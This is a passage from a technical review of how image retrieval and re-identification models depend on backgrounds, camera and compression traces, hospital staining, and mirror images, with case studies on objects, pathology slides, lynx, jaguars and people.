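Accuracy may fall because a cut-out bicycle on an abstract pattern looks unlike anything in the training data, rather than because the model relied on the old background. The small loss on cars counts against this, since the car pictures were edited in the same way. The retrained models are less useful for deciding between the two explanations, because they were trained on edited pictures and should improve under either one. Their score of 24.09% does show that the masks left enough of the products to recognise.

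Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, examined the objection more closely on ten newer general-purpose models. They averaged each model's features over the object's positions only, so no background position entered the embedding directly. When they painted everything outside the object grey and left the gallery unedited, the embedding still changed, because earlier layers mix information from the surroundings into the object's positions.

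In their main test, they ran about 3,200 queries against a gallery of about 845,000 objects and counted any object of the same category as correct. They repeated the test on ILIAS, a collection for finding one specific object again. The table shows five of the models. The share kept is Recall@1 with grey surroundings divided by Recall@1 with the full picture.

| Model | Recall@1, full picture | Recall@1, grey surroundings | Share kept, same category | Share kept, same object |
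|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G/14 | 88.2% | 59.3% | 67% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 68.2% | 45.0% | 66% | 85% |
| SigLIP2-L | 81.2% | 40.7% | 50% | 79% |
| EVA-02-CLIP | 76.7% | 37.0% | 48% | 76% |
| EVA-02-MIM | 66.3% | 18.5% | 28% | 36% |

The losses in the category search are large, especially for small objects. On average, the ten models kept 20% of their accuracy on the smallest third of the objects and 80% on the largest third. Some of this dependence on the surroundings is hardly a fault, since a small round thing in a park probably is a frisbee, and a person would use the park too. Meivar and Avidan therefore say that they measure how much the models depend on the surroundings, not whether that dependence is spurious.

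Searching for a specific object is closer to what Kobs and Hotho tested, and in that search the best current model loses only 2%. The comparison with the eBay models is rough, because Meivar and Avidan edited only the query and searched 4,653 pictures without the full benchmark's 100 million distractors. Still, the eBay result clearly doesn't hold for every model.

The objection is partly right, because the grey itself acted as a background. When grey surroundings made a search fail, the object's embedding had usually moved towards the embeddings of objects photographed against plain backgrounds. A third of all the changed results were kites, which presumably have plain sky behind them.

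But the effect persisted with other edits. Softening the cut edge raised the share kept by only 1.2 percentage points. Filling the surroundings with a blurred copy of the scene raised it by 9 to 12 points for the two strongest self-supervised models (models trained on pictures alone). Shuffling the pixels of the surroundings removed that gain, so it had come from the blurred scene and not from a more natural texture. Meivar and Avidan also pasted the objects into other real scenes. Recall@1 fell for all ten models, and for eight of them it fell at least as much as with grey surroundings. This test isn't conclusive on its own, because a pasted object has the wrong lighting and the new scene may be misleading.

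*NearID* (Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles by making the altered picture the wrong match. The team started with generated pictures of one object in different places, then had image generators replace the object in one picture with a similar but different one, keeping the background. The altered picture scored higher than the true match, which had a different background, more often than not. The true match scored higher in only 20.9% of comparisons for CLIP, 34.6% for DINOv2 and 48.8% for SigLIP2, where random scores would give 50%. These results are harder to attribute to the altered picture looking strange, because that should have lowered its score.

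These figures are a worst case because the altered picture contains an exact copy of the background, which two real photographs never share. The true match may also show the object from another side, so part of the failure could come from the change of viewpoint.

Newer training methods reduce the dependence, with less of a drawback than Kobs and Hotho found on products. Cvejic and colleagues trained a small network on top of SigLIP 2, using the altered pictures as wrong answers, and it ranked the true match higher in 99.7% of comparisons. The figure is likely to be lower for ordinary photographs, because the test pictures came from the same kind of generator as the training pictures. Meivar and Avidan trained a small add-on that moves a model's embedding of an object in tight surroundings closer to its embedding of the same object in wide ones. On INSTRE, another collection of specific objects,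 it raised the mAP on unedited pictures by 3.6 to 11.9 points. Training with ordinary image distortions instead lowered the score for two of the models, so the gain seems to come from varying the surroundings. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that with its training method, a new background shifted bird embeddings only about a tenth as much as in the original CLIP and SigLIP 2.

### Traces of the camera and the file

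A background occupies only part of a picture, but cameras and software affect all of it, often invisibly. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of these effects in the embeddings of 47 models. The models fall into three groups: those trained with class labels, those trained on pictures alone, and image–text models such as CLIP.

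Researchers first processed ordinary pictures with different settings and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from each picture's embedding. There were six settings for JPEG compression, so guessing would be right 17% of the time, and three each for sharpening and resizing. With embeddings from image–text models, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. Its accuracy was generally lowest with models trained on pictures alone.

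Cameras are harder to study, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera details stored in their files, and put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set. They also blacked out the central 95% of every picture, which left too little for the models to recognise its subject. Every image–text model still identified the camera's manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would give 11%.

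This shows that the information is present, but a similarity score might still not depend on it. A test on whole pictures therefore measured what share of each one's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. The share was 70.0% for one CLIP model, 59.0% for SigLIP, 54.1% for DINOv2 and 53.1% for a vision transformer trained with labels.

The paper gives no chance level for these figures. If a fraction p of the collection comes from smartphones, random neighbours would match the query's camera type p² + (1 − p)² of the time. That is 58% for a 70 to 30 split and 50% for an even split, which is the minimum. With 50 neighbours instead of ten, the lowest share was 52.4%, so chance is probably close to 50%. CLIP's 70.0% is well above that, and DINOv2's 54.1% is only slightly above it. Some of the excess may reflect what people photograph with their phones, since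 the subject was visible in this test.

A second collection, PairCams, removes that doubt. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. A model received one photograph and had to find its partner among pictures of other things. In one version of the test, those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the photograph the model received, and in the other version they came from the same type as the partner. If the camera had no effect, both versions would be equally hard.

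All the models did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query, and image–text models showed the largest gap. A model with almost perfect Recall@1 in the easier version could fall below 85%. Ramos and colleagues write that the models "consistently fail" here, which is too strong for a model that still finds most of the matching pictures. But the pictures were unedited, so the objection about strange composites doesn't apply. Person re-identification has a similar difficulty with pictures from the same camera.

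### When processing agrees or conflicts with content

Ramos and colleagues also varied the relationship between how the pictures were processed and what they showed. For each test picture, they prepared a separate set of reference pictures and predicted the test picture's class from its nearest neighbours in that set. As a hypothetical example, suppose the closest picture of the right class scores 0.60 on content, the closest picture of a wrong class scores 0.58, and sharing the query's compression adds 0.05. If only the wrong-class picture shares that compression, its score rises to 0.63 and it ranks above the right-class picture.

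| Design | Right-class pictures | Wrong-class pictures | Toy scores, right and wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All same | Query's compression | Query's compression | 0.65 and 0.63 |
| All different | Other compression | Other compression | 0.60 and 0.58 |
| Agreement | Query's compression | Other compression | 0.65 and 0.58 |
| Conflict | Other compression | Query's compression | 0.60 and 0.63 |

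The wrong class wins only in the last row. The real results followed this pattern for the models that were sensitive to processing. Their accuracy changed a great deal under agreement and conflict, but stayed close to the all-same baseline when every reference picture differed from the query or when the researchers assigned the settings at random. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Interpolation, the method for filling in pixels during resizing, mostly made no difference.

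A common robustness test degrades all the test pictures in the same way and checks whether accuracy drops. This is the setup in the second row, and a model can pass it while still ranking by compression when the pictures that match the query in compression differ from those that match it in content. Complete conflict between compression and content is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, but individual queries can come close to it. For example, a shop's gallery might consist of pictures processed by one program, plus a few stray phone pictures. If a customer searches with a phone picture, those few might rank too high.

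Ramos and colleagues suspected that image–text models keep these traces because their training rarely distorts the pictures. When they trained a CLIP model with random changes of colour and blur, the traces of processing became much weaker. Traces of the camera weakened less, and less consistently. The lack of distortion can't be the only cause, because SigLIP is also trained without heavy distortion but retains less information about JPEG compression than other image–text models.

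### Tissue slides from the same hospital

In medicine, traces of this kind can affect a diagnosis. Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue, and hospitals differ in how they cut, stain and scan them. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, asked whether models trained on such slides place an image near others of the same cancer or near others from the same hospital. They took 2,000 small images covering five cancer types and five sources of slides (called centres), and computed a robustness index for ten models:

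R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts cover the 50 nearest neighbours of every image. An index below 1 means the centre affects which images lie close together more than the cancer type does. Nine of the ten models scored below 1. The lowest was Phikon-v2 at 0.74, and the exception was Virchow2 at 1.2. A random arrangement would also give 1 here, because the cancer types and the centres have the same mix of group sizes, so an index near 1 does not by itself show that a model is good.

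They then examined the errors of a classifier that assigns each image the most common cancer type among its neighbours. For two cancer types with images from all five centres, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. In these errors, slides that looked alike because the same laboratory had stained them outnumbered slides of the same disease.

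A larger study has since confirmed the problem. BIFOLD researchers worked with the company Aignostics and others to build PathoROB, a benchmark with about 100,000 images from 34 centres. They tested 20 models and could identify which hospital an image came from using its embedding, with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the image came from a hospital it had associated with healthy samples.

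PathoROB uses a revised index, from 0 to 1, that counts only neighbours sharing either the class or the hospital but not both. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives a range of 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) objects that images without any such neighbours are left out of the score without notice, so two models may be scored on different images. Small differences between models are therefore doubtful, though these exclusions hardly explain why a classifier can identify the hospital so reliably.

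Retraining can reduce the dependence here too. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that every retrained model gained between 0.048 and 0.366 on the index, and most ended up near 0.9. It is less clear how much of the dependence should remain. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols among the differences between centres, but hospitals may also treat different patients, so some differences between their slides could be real biology.

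### Why heat maps show these traces poorly

A heat map can point to a logo or a brick wall, but a stain or a compression setting affects the whole image. Suppose two tissue images, each divided into 196 patches, have a similarity of 0.80, and 0.20 of it comes from the shared stain. If that 0.20 is spread evenly over all 38,416 pairs of patches, each pair contributes about 0.000005. Twenty pairs of matching cells that contribute 0.01 each would also add up to 0.20, but each of them would contribute about 1,900 times as much as a pair linked only by the stain. A drawing of the strongest pairs would therefore leave out the stain, just as it can leave out a large background.

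Adding up the scores within a mask works for a background but not for a stain, because the stain also colours the cells and part of its contribution is counted as cells matching cells. A bright spot on a cell could reflect either the cell's shape or its colour.

Methods that cover parts of the picture also work poorly here, as they do whenever any one of several causes is enough to produce a match. Ramos and colleagues could still recover camera information from the outer 5% of a photograph, so covering any one region leaves plenty of the trace in the others. This is an inference from how the methods work, because they did not test heat maps. Changing the whole picture at once may be a better test, for example by saving the query and every gallery picture with the same compression and comparing the new ranking with the old one.

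## Do animal identification systems recognise the animal?

The background of a wildlife photograph is often a good clue to which individual animal it shows. Many animals keep to a territory, so most pictures of a given lynx come from the same few places. Researchers often use camera traps, which are fixed to a tree or post and take pictures when something moves. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of camera traps in the UK, points out that each camera records the same background for months or years, and that one passing animal typically triggers a burst of nearly identical frames. Frames from the same burst share the animal, its pose, the light and the leaves behind it.

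Picek, Neumann and Matas (2024), in *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling*, measured how well a network can identify an animal from the background alone. Their collection has 6,743 camera-trap pictures of 103 Eurasian lynx at 81 places. They trained the network on only the background pixels of pictures from before 2020 and tested it on later ones. It named the right lynx 27.1% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. At places where the training pictures did not show that lynx, it was right only 3.5% of the time, so it had evidently learned where each lynx lives. Bursts of pictures taken moments apart can't explain the 27.1%, because the test pictures date from later years.

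### Searching with and without the animal

Upadhyay and colleagues built a general test for this problem, called Counterfactual Foreground Retrieval (CFR), which extends the edited searches for humpback whales described earlier. They used the segmentation program SAM 3 to make masks for 457,238 pictures in 34 datasets, covering animals from zebrafish to right whales. Against 400 masks drawn by hand, the median overlap was 98.2%. The masks give four views of each picture:

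| View | What remains |
|---|---|
| Full image | Everything |
| Foreground-only | The animal, with a flat colour around it |
| Shortcut-only | The surroundings, with a flat colour over the animal |
| Silhouette-only | A black shape with the animal's outline, on a flat colour |

They run the same queries against the same gallery in each view, editing the query and gallery pictures alike. If R is the Retrieval@1 in one view and R_rand is the chance rate, the signal in that view is

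S = max(0, R − R_rand)

They combine the signals into two numbers:

SSI = min(1, S_shortcut / S_full)

CFR = min(S_full, S_foreground) / (1 − R_rand)

The Shortcut Signal Indicator (SSI) is the share of the ordinary result that a model can reproduce without seeing the animal's markings. S_shortcut is the model's result on the shortcut-only view, or on the silhouette-only view if that result is better and the outline is not an intended feature. The CFR score is high only if the model does well on both the full pictures and the animal alone.

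The following example uses DINOv3, a general-purpose model, on two species with distinctive coats:

| | Saimaa ringed seals | Plains zebras |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Full image | 46.6% | 82.1% |
| Foreground-only | 24.4% | 81.6% |
| Shortcut-only | 39.1% | 3.2% |
| SSI | (39.1 − 0.7) / (46.6 − 0.7) = 0.84 | (3.2 − 3.0) / (82.1 − 3.0) = 0.003 |
| CFR | (24.4 − 0.7) / (100 − 0.7) = 0.24 | (81.6 − 3.0) / (100 − 3.0) = 0.81 |

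DINOv3's Retrieval@1 is 46.6% on the unaltered images. It falls by 7.5 percentage points when the seal is painted over and by 22.2 when everything else is painted over, so the 46.6% is poor evidence that DINOv3 can recognise a seal by its coat. The coats are hard to use because their ring patterns have low contrast and the seals' bodies change shape, as mentioned in *Transformer for Object Re-Identification* (2024), a survey of the field.

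The zebra result is partly due to the stripes and probably partly due to the cropping, because the pictures show only the animal's flank and leave little background for a model to use. Tight cropping doesn't always stop a model from using the background, though. On pictures of brown bears' heads, DINOv3 finds the right bear for 99.0% of the queries with the full pictures, and still does for 72.4% when the head is painted over. Some of those remaining matches may come from the shape of the head, which might be fair evidence of which bear it is.

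The two numbers have to be read together. Here are some results for the animal re-identification models MiewID and MegaDescriptor:

| Animals | Model | Full image | Foreground-only | Shortcut-only | SSI | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead turtles | MiewID | 96.9% | 95.8% | 11.4% | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Zoo tigers | MiewID | 94.1% | 91.0% | 86.0% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Giant pandas | MiewID | 56.1% | 46.3% | 52.3% | 0.93 | 0.45 |
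| Giant pandas | MegaDescriptor | 97.3% | 78.8% | 67.3% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Dolphins | MiewID | 45.8% | 29.9% | 35.4% | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Dolphins | MegaDescriptor | 85.2% | 35.6% | 61.4% | 0.72 | 0.35 |

The turtle result is reassuring because MiewID does almost as well with the turtle alone and poorly without it. MiewID can find the right tiger from either the animal alone or the zoo around it. On the dolphins, MegaDescriptor beats MiewID by 39.4 points with the full pictures but by only 5.7 with the dolphin alone. Someone choosing a model by its accuracy on full pictures would therefore greatly overestimate how much better MegaDescriptor is at recognising the dolphins themselves.

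These figures reflect the datasets and models together, and do not predict results on new photographs. Both models were trained on some of the public collections used in such tests, so they may have memorised some of the surroundings.

### Training on the animal alone

As with the objects on grey surroundings, a low foreground-only score may mean only that the edited pictures are unfamiliar to the model. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this by training four versions of MegaDescriptor on the same 22 datasets. They trained one version only on full pictures. For the other three, each training picture showed the animal alone with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, and was otherwise left whole.

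A dataset is classed as shortcut-driven if its SSI is above 0.5 and its CFR is below 0.5. Of the 34 datasets, seven were shortcut-driven for the ordinary version, seven for the 25% version, four for the 50% version and three for the 75% version. On the giant pandas, the SSI fell from above 0.5 to below it, while the CFR stayed above 0.5. The same happened with spotted hyenas, which were not in the training data, so the benefit can carry over to a new species.

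Unfamiliar pictures therefore explain part of the problem. But some datasets left the shortcut-driven group only because their SSI fell, while their CFR stayed low. The training made the surroundings in those datasets less useful to the model without making it good at recognising individual animals. On cattle filmed from a drone, both SSI and CFR stayed high in every version.

### The outline that remains

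The two models are almost equally accurate on the humpback whales, but the SSI is 0.81 for MiewID and 0.32 for MegaDescriptor. The shortcut-only view still shows the outline of the tail, which is an intended feature for humpbacks, so this difference is not enough to conclude that MiewID relies more on the sea and MegaDescriptor more on the whale.

Upadhyay and colleagues leave the silhouette-only view out of the SSI for such species, but the shortcut-only view still contains the outline. MiewID may therefore score 0.81 because it is better at matching outlines, which would be a strength. The same doubt applies to the dolphins, since people identify them partly by the contour of the dorsal fin.

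One check would be to compare the two models on the silhouette-only view. If MiewID found about 70% of the whales from a black shape, the outline would be enough to explain its result. Another check would be to fill the hole with plausible scenery, so that little of the outline remains.

Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, did the second of these for jaguars. They used photographs of 31 jaguars from the Pantanal wetlands in Brazil, with 1,895 pictures for training and 371 for testing. An image generator replaced each jaguar in the test pictures with tropical vegetation, a step known as inpainting. They then compared the mAP on these pictures with the mAP on the jaguar alone:

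BG/FG = mAP(inpainted background) / mAP(jaguar only)

They averaged the scores for each jaguar first, so that jaguars with many photographs would not dominate.

For MSv2, a version of MiewID, the mAP was about 0.25 with a jaguar-shaped hole in the picture and 0.15 with the hole filled. For MegaDescriptor, it was 0.29 and 0.22. So the hole supplied a good part of the signal, even though people identify jaguars by their spots, not their outline. A humpback's tail has a more individual outline, so the hole could matter more in the whale pictures. Until someone fills those holes, the gap between 0.81 and 0.32 is weak evidence about which model relies on the water.

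### Jaguars against the vegetation

The researchers first tested 16 models as published, with no training on the jaguars. These are five of them:

| Model | mAP, full image | mAP, jaguar only | mAP, inpainted background | BG/FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.52 |
| EVA-02 | 0.281 | 0.303 | 0.200 | 0.66 |
| MegaDescriptor | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.206 | 1.03 |
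| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.278 | 1.17 |

The ratio ranged from 0.52 to 1.17. It exceeded 1.0 for three of the 16 models: EfficientNetV2-M, I-JEPA and meFeM-B, a model for matching faces. These three ranked the pictures better from the vegetation than from the jaguar. I-JEPA did better with the jaguar removed than with the full picture. (The paper's text says three of 14 models, but its table lists 16. A fourth model, at 0.997, appears as 1.00 after rounding.)

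A ratio can be high because a model scores well on the background or because it scores poorly on the jaguar. EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2-M score about the same on the inpainted backgrounds, 0.200 and 0.206, but their ratios are 0.66 and 1.03 because EVA-02 scores much higher on the jaguar alone. The ratio also includes the score a model would get by chance. A random ranking of these test pictures would have an mAP of about 0.04, and subtracting that from both scores would lower MiewID-MSv2's ratio to 0.43 and raise I-JEPA's to 1.21.

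MiewID-MSv2 has the same architecture as EfficientNetV2-M but was trained on wildlife. It does better on the jaguars and worse on the backgrounds, which suggests that the difference comes from the training data.

The backgrounds may help partly because some pictures come from the same encounter. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues removed near-duplicates before dividing the pictures, but they compared the jaguars without the backgrounds. Two pictures of one jaguar on the same riverbank could therefore both remain if its pose had changed.

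The researchers also computed the ratio for 102 models, made up of the 16 published models and 86 versions they had trained further on the jaguar pictures. The ratio averaged 0.40 and exceeded 1.0 for only three models, all among the 16 published ones. For someone who plans to download a model and use it unchanged, three in 16 is therefore a more relevant figure than three in 102.

### Matching a coat with its mirror image

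Jaguars add another difficulty because their left and right sides have different spots. Flipping a photograph of the left side gives a pattern that no jaguar has. A model that treats a photograph and its mirror image as equivalent could confuse one jaguar's left side with another's right side. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues measured this by removing the background and computing the similarity score between each picture and its mirror image.

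The average was 0.752 for MiewID-MSv2, 0.914 for MegaDescriptor, 0.968 for I-JEPA and 0.997 for EVA-02. The researchers attribute MiewID's low value to its training on wildlife, but MegaDescriptor also trained on wildlife, so that can't be the whole reason. The labels may explain more. According to *Multispecies Animal Re-ID Using a Large Community-Curated Dataset* (2024), which introduced MiewID, the model's training data labels the left and right views of an animal as different individuals if the markings on its two sides differ, as they do in cheetahs and giraffes. Training on such labels makes the model represent the two sides as less similar. For species identified by an outline, such as the shape of a dorsal fin, opposite views can be labelled as the same individual.

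Mirror similarity only roughly predicts how mirroring will affect search results. Some models give high cosines to almost any two jaguars, so 0.96 can mean different things in different models. When the researchers used mirrored pictures as queries, mAP fell by 13% for MiewID-MSv2 and by 14% for ResNet152, although ResNet152's mirror similarity was 0.961. When they scanned the 1,895 training pictures with MegaDescriptor, only two mirrored pictures were more similar to a different jaguar than to their own originals.

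The mirror results are also weak evidence of how much a model relies on the background. Across 15 of the models, the rank correlation between mirror similarity and the BG/FG ratio was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.77. EVA-02 has a fairly low ratio but barely distinguishes a coat from its mirror image, so a model that passes one test may still fail the other.

Developers often flip training pictures at random to get more variety. The researchers compared two versions of MiewID trained on the jaguars, one with flips and one without. When query and gallery showed the same side of the animal, flips lowered the mAP from 0.716 to 0.632. When they showed opposite sides, the mAP was 0.477 without flips and 0.490 with them. This difference is too small to mean much, since three runs of a similar model gave values from 0.513 to 0.633 on opposite sides.

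A model can match opposite sides of a jaguar even though the spots differ, possibly because it has learned which left side belongs with which right side. It could have learned this because the test pictures show the same 31 jaguars as the training pictures, but this would not help with a new jaguar. Face shape or build may also contribute, and these cues would still help with new jaguars. Other species can be easier to match. Studies of sea turtles have found enough resemblance between the two sides of the face to improve identification.

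### What training on the jaguars achieved

Rueda-Toicen and colleagues tried several ways of training the models on jaguar pictures with the background removed. The simplest used the ArcFace loss function. Another added a mirror penalty, which pushes each picture away from its mirror image. A third used Lorentz embeddings, which place pictures in a curved space instead of a flat one.

| Model | mAP, jaguar only | mAP, inpainted background | BG/FG |
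|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2, as published | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.52 |
| With ArcFace | 0.472 | 0.148 | 0.31 |
| With ArcFace and mirror penalty | 0.560 | 0.139 | 0.25 |
| MiewID-MSv3, as published | 0.304 | 0.178 | 0.59 |
| With Lorentz embeddings | 0.637 | 0.105 | 0.16 |

ArcFace lowered the ratio from 0.52 to 0.31 because the model became much better at recognising the jaguars. Its mAP on the inpainted backgrounds hardly changed. The jaguar now has more influence relative to the vegetation, which is an improvement, but this does not mean that the background has gone from the embedding. With Lorentz embeddings, the background mAP did fall, from 0.178 to 0.105.

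The evidence for the mirror penalty is mixed. In the test reported in the table, eight of nine settings gave a higher mAP on the full pictures than ArcFace alone. But when the researchers trained MiewID-MSv3 three times with the penalty and three times without, and corrected for the number of comparisons, they found no reliable difference in search accuracy with either ArcFace or Lorentz embeddings.

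With a third loss function, the triplet loss, the penalty cut mirror similarity from 0.741 to 0.435 but raised the BG/FG ratio from 0.15 to 0.31. The increase on the inpainted backgrounds was statistically reliable for two of the three sets of generated vegetation. So a fix for one shortcut can strengthen another, and a developer who measured only mirror similarity would have missed this.

The same 31 jaguars appear in training and testing, so these results show the training's effect only for known animals at known places. The researchers say other species and sites still need testing.

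### Using the background as evidence

So far the background has counted as a fault. Picek and colleagues argue that it can be useful evidence if a system handles it separately. A naturalist who sees a blurred lynx in a valley where one particular lynx lives will reasonably suspect that it is the resident. Their method combines the coat and the place in the same way:

p(lynx k | picture) ∝ Φₖ(coat) × Ψₖ(place)

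Φₖ comes from a network that sees only the animal, and measures how well the coat fits lynx k. Ψₖ is the prior, the probability of finding lynx k at this place before anyone looks at the coat. In the simplest version, Ψₖ falls with the distance dₖ between the camera and the place where lynx k appeared most often in the training data:

Ψₖ = exp(−α dₖ) / Z

Here α sets how quickly the probability falls, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A second version measures the distance from the lynx's last known position, which the system updates as it identifies new pictures.

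Suppose lynx A scores 0.55 for coat and 0.2 for location, while lynx B scores 0.45 and 0.8. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.11 for A and 0.36 for B, so the system chooses B. If the coat is clear and the coat scores are 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B, the products are 0.19 and 0.04, and the system chooses A even though the location favours B. This works only if the network's confidence is realistic. If the network gave A 0.95 for a blurred coat, the coat score would wrongly outweigh the location. The researchers therefore trained the network to be less confident about individuals with few training pictures.

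The table gives the accuracy on all test pictures and on those from new places, where the training data did not show the same lynx. The versions with a prior base it on the lynx's last known position.

| What the system uses | All test pictures | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 49.7% | 13.9% |
| Lynx only | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Lynx only, adjusted confidence | 52.5% | 19.1% |
| The same, plus place estimated from the background | 57.1% | 17.2% |
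| The same, plus place from GPS | 60.9% | 19.6% |
| Lynx only, with the camera's name painted into the picture | 52.1% | 11.0% |

The prior improves overall accuracy, adding 8.4 points to the adjusted network when GPS is available. At new places, it adds only half a point with GPS and lowers accuracy by 1.9 points when the system has to estimate the place from the background. The paper's abstract says accuracy doubles at new places, but the table shows a rise of about two fifths, from 13.9% to 19.6%. Nearly all of that rise came from removing the background and adjusting the confidence.

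The last row shows best why the two kinds of evidence should be kept apart. Painting the camera's name into the picture gave the network similar information about the place, but without a separate formula to limit its influence. The network used the name as a shortcut, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points overall but fell by 5.3 at new places.

A prior based on place is most useful when the coat is unclear, the animal usually stays at home and the location is reliable. It can mislead when an animal moves or when a newcomer takes over a territory. The system can match a newcomer only to lynx already on record, so it will tend to name the previous resident. In the version that updates each animal's position, one wrong identification could make the next one less accurate. Researchers studying where lynx travel should be careful with identifications based on the assumption that lynx stay near home.

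For loggerhead turtles, the team had no exact locations and used time instead, giving a higher prior to turtles seen recently. This raised accuracy from 21.7% to 25.7%. Removing the background had raised it from 16.5% to 21.6%. In an earlier study of the same turtles, which used a different loss function, removing the background lowered accuracy from 17.1% to 14.3%. Whether removing the background helps therefore depends on how the network is trained as well as on the animal.

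### Keeping near-copies out of the test

Many published accuracy figures come from a random split, in which pictures are assigned by chance to a training set or a test set. Frames from one burst of photographs then end up in both sets, and the system can identify a test picture by finding its near-copy. *WildlifeReID-10k* (Adam, Čermák and colleagues, 2024) combines 37 datasets, with 140,488 pictures of 10,772 animals in total, and divides them in two ways that keep most near-copies in the same set.

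If the dates are known, a time-aware split puts the oldest 85% or so of each animal's observations in the training set and the rest in the test set. This keeps pictures from one encounter together.

Most of the datasets have no dates, so the researchers use a similarity-aware split. They compute an embedding of every picture with DINOv2 and link two pictures of the same animal if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Pictures connected by a chain of links form a cluster. With a threshold of 0.97, for example, pictures A and C with a similarity of 0.95 are still in the same cluster if each has a similarity of 0.98 with picture B. Every cluster goes into the training set, and the test set draws only on pictures with no linked near-copy.

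Datasets that include dates make it possible to check the clusters. With a threshold of 0.97 for every dataset, the method found 5,601 duplicates among 45,637 pictures and grouped 685 pictures with others from a different date. Choosing a threshold by eye for each dataset raised the number of duplicates found to 8,206 and lowered the number of these errors to 464.

The effect on MiewID's measured accuracy was very different for the two splits:

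| Datasets | Random split | Stricter split |
|---|---|---|
| With dates (time-aware) | 81.5% | 69.2% |
| Without dates (similarity-aware) | 80.8% | 79.3% |

These figures are for animals that also appear in the training set. On a harder task, in which the system must also recognise that an animal is new, the combined score fell from 72.6% to 55.9% with the time-aware split. (The paper's text assigns the 12.3-point drop to this harder task, but its table shows a drop of 16.7 points there.)

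The similarity-aware split may be less strict because it catches only pictures that look nearly identical. Two photographs from one afternoon, with the animal in different poses in front of the same tree, could fall below the threshold and end up on opposite sides of the split. The datasets without dates may also contain fewer near-copies, so the table can't show whether the split is less strict. Leakage doesn't account for the whole 12.3-point drop, since animals also grow, age and get scars between the earlier and later pictures.

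Even a perfect time-aware split does not remove the clues given by the territory and the camera. Picek and colleagues split their lynx pictures by date, but more than a quarter could still be identified from the background alone. *Standing on Open Shoulders*, which concerns species rather than individuals, reports that a check after a careful split found no near-copies between the sets, but 16% to 18% of the validation and test pictures still shared a camera's view with a training picture. Detecting reliance on a familiar place requires measuring accuracy separately for animals photographed where the training data does not show them. For the lynx, this accuracy was 13.9% when the model was given the whole picture, compared with 49.7% overall.

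## Do systems that identify people match the person?

A familiar background often helps a model identify an individual lynx, because lynx keep to their territories. It tends to mislead the model in person re-identification, where the task is to find someone seen by one surveillance camera in pictures from other cameras. The correct match has a different background from the query, and the pictures that share the query's background mostly show other people. Researchers call a model's tendency to give similar embeddings to pictures from the same camera "camera bias". Its sources include the camera's fixed view, angle and lighting, as well as the traces of hardware and processing that general image models pick up.

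### Measuring camera bias

Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, clustered each model's embeddings and checked how closely the clusters matched the cameras that took the pictures. They measured this with normalised mutual information (NMI), which on their scale is 0 if clusters and cameras are unrelated and 100 if they coincide.

Even perfect clusters, one for each person, would have some NMI with the cameras, because not everyone walks past every camera. The last row of the table gives this baseline, and the bias is the amount above it. All four models were trained on MSMT17, a collection of 126,441 pictures from 15 cameras, so the other three collections are new to them. The people in PersonX are computer-generated.

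| Model | Trained with identity labels? | MSMT17 | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | PersonX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | No | 32.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 20.6 |
| TransReID-SSL | No | 27.1 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 12.5 |
| TransReID | Yes | 23.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| SOLIDER | Yes | 21.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Perfect clusters | | 19.2 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that existing models have a large camera bias on new collections, whatever their training or architecture. CC's results fit this conclusion, exceeding the baseline by 10.7 to 20.6 points on the new collections, but SOLIDER never exceeds it by more than 2.8 points. TransReID-SSL exceeds it by 7.9 points on MSMT17 but by only 3.3 on Market-1501, so by this measure the bias does not grow on every new collection. The results after the researchers remove the bias are stronger evidence that it grows.

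### Subtracting the camera from the embedding

For each camera c, they compute the mean m_c and the standard deviation σ_c of every embedding number over that camera's pictures. They then replace each embedding f with

f̂ = (f − m_c) / σ_c

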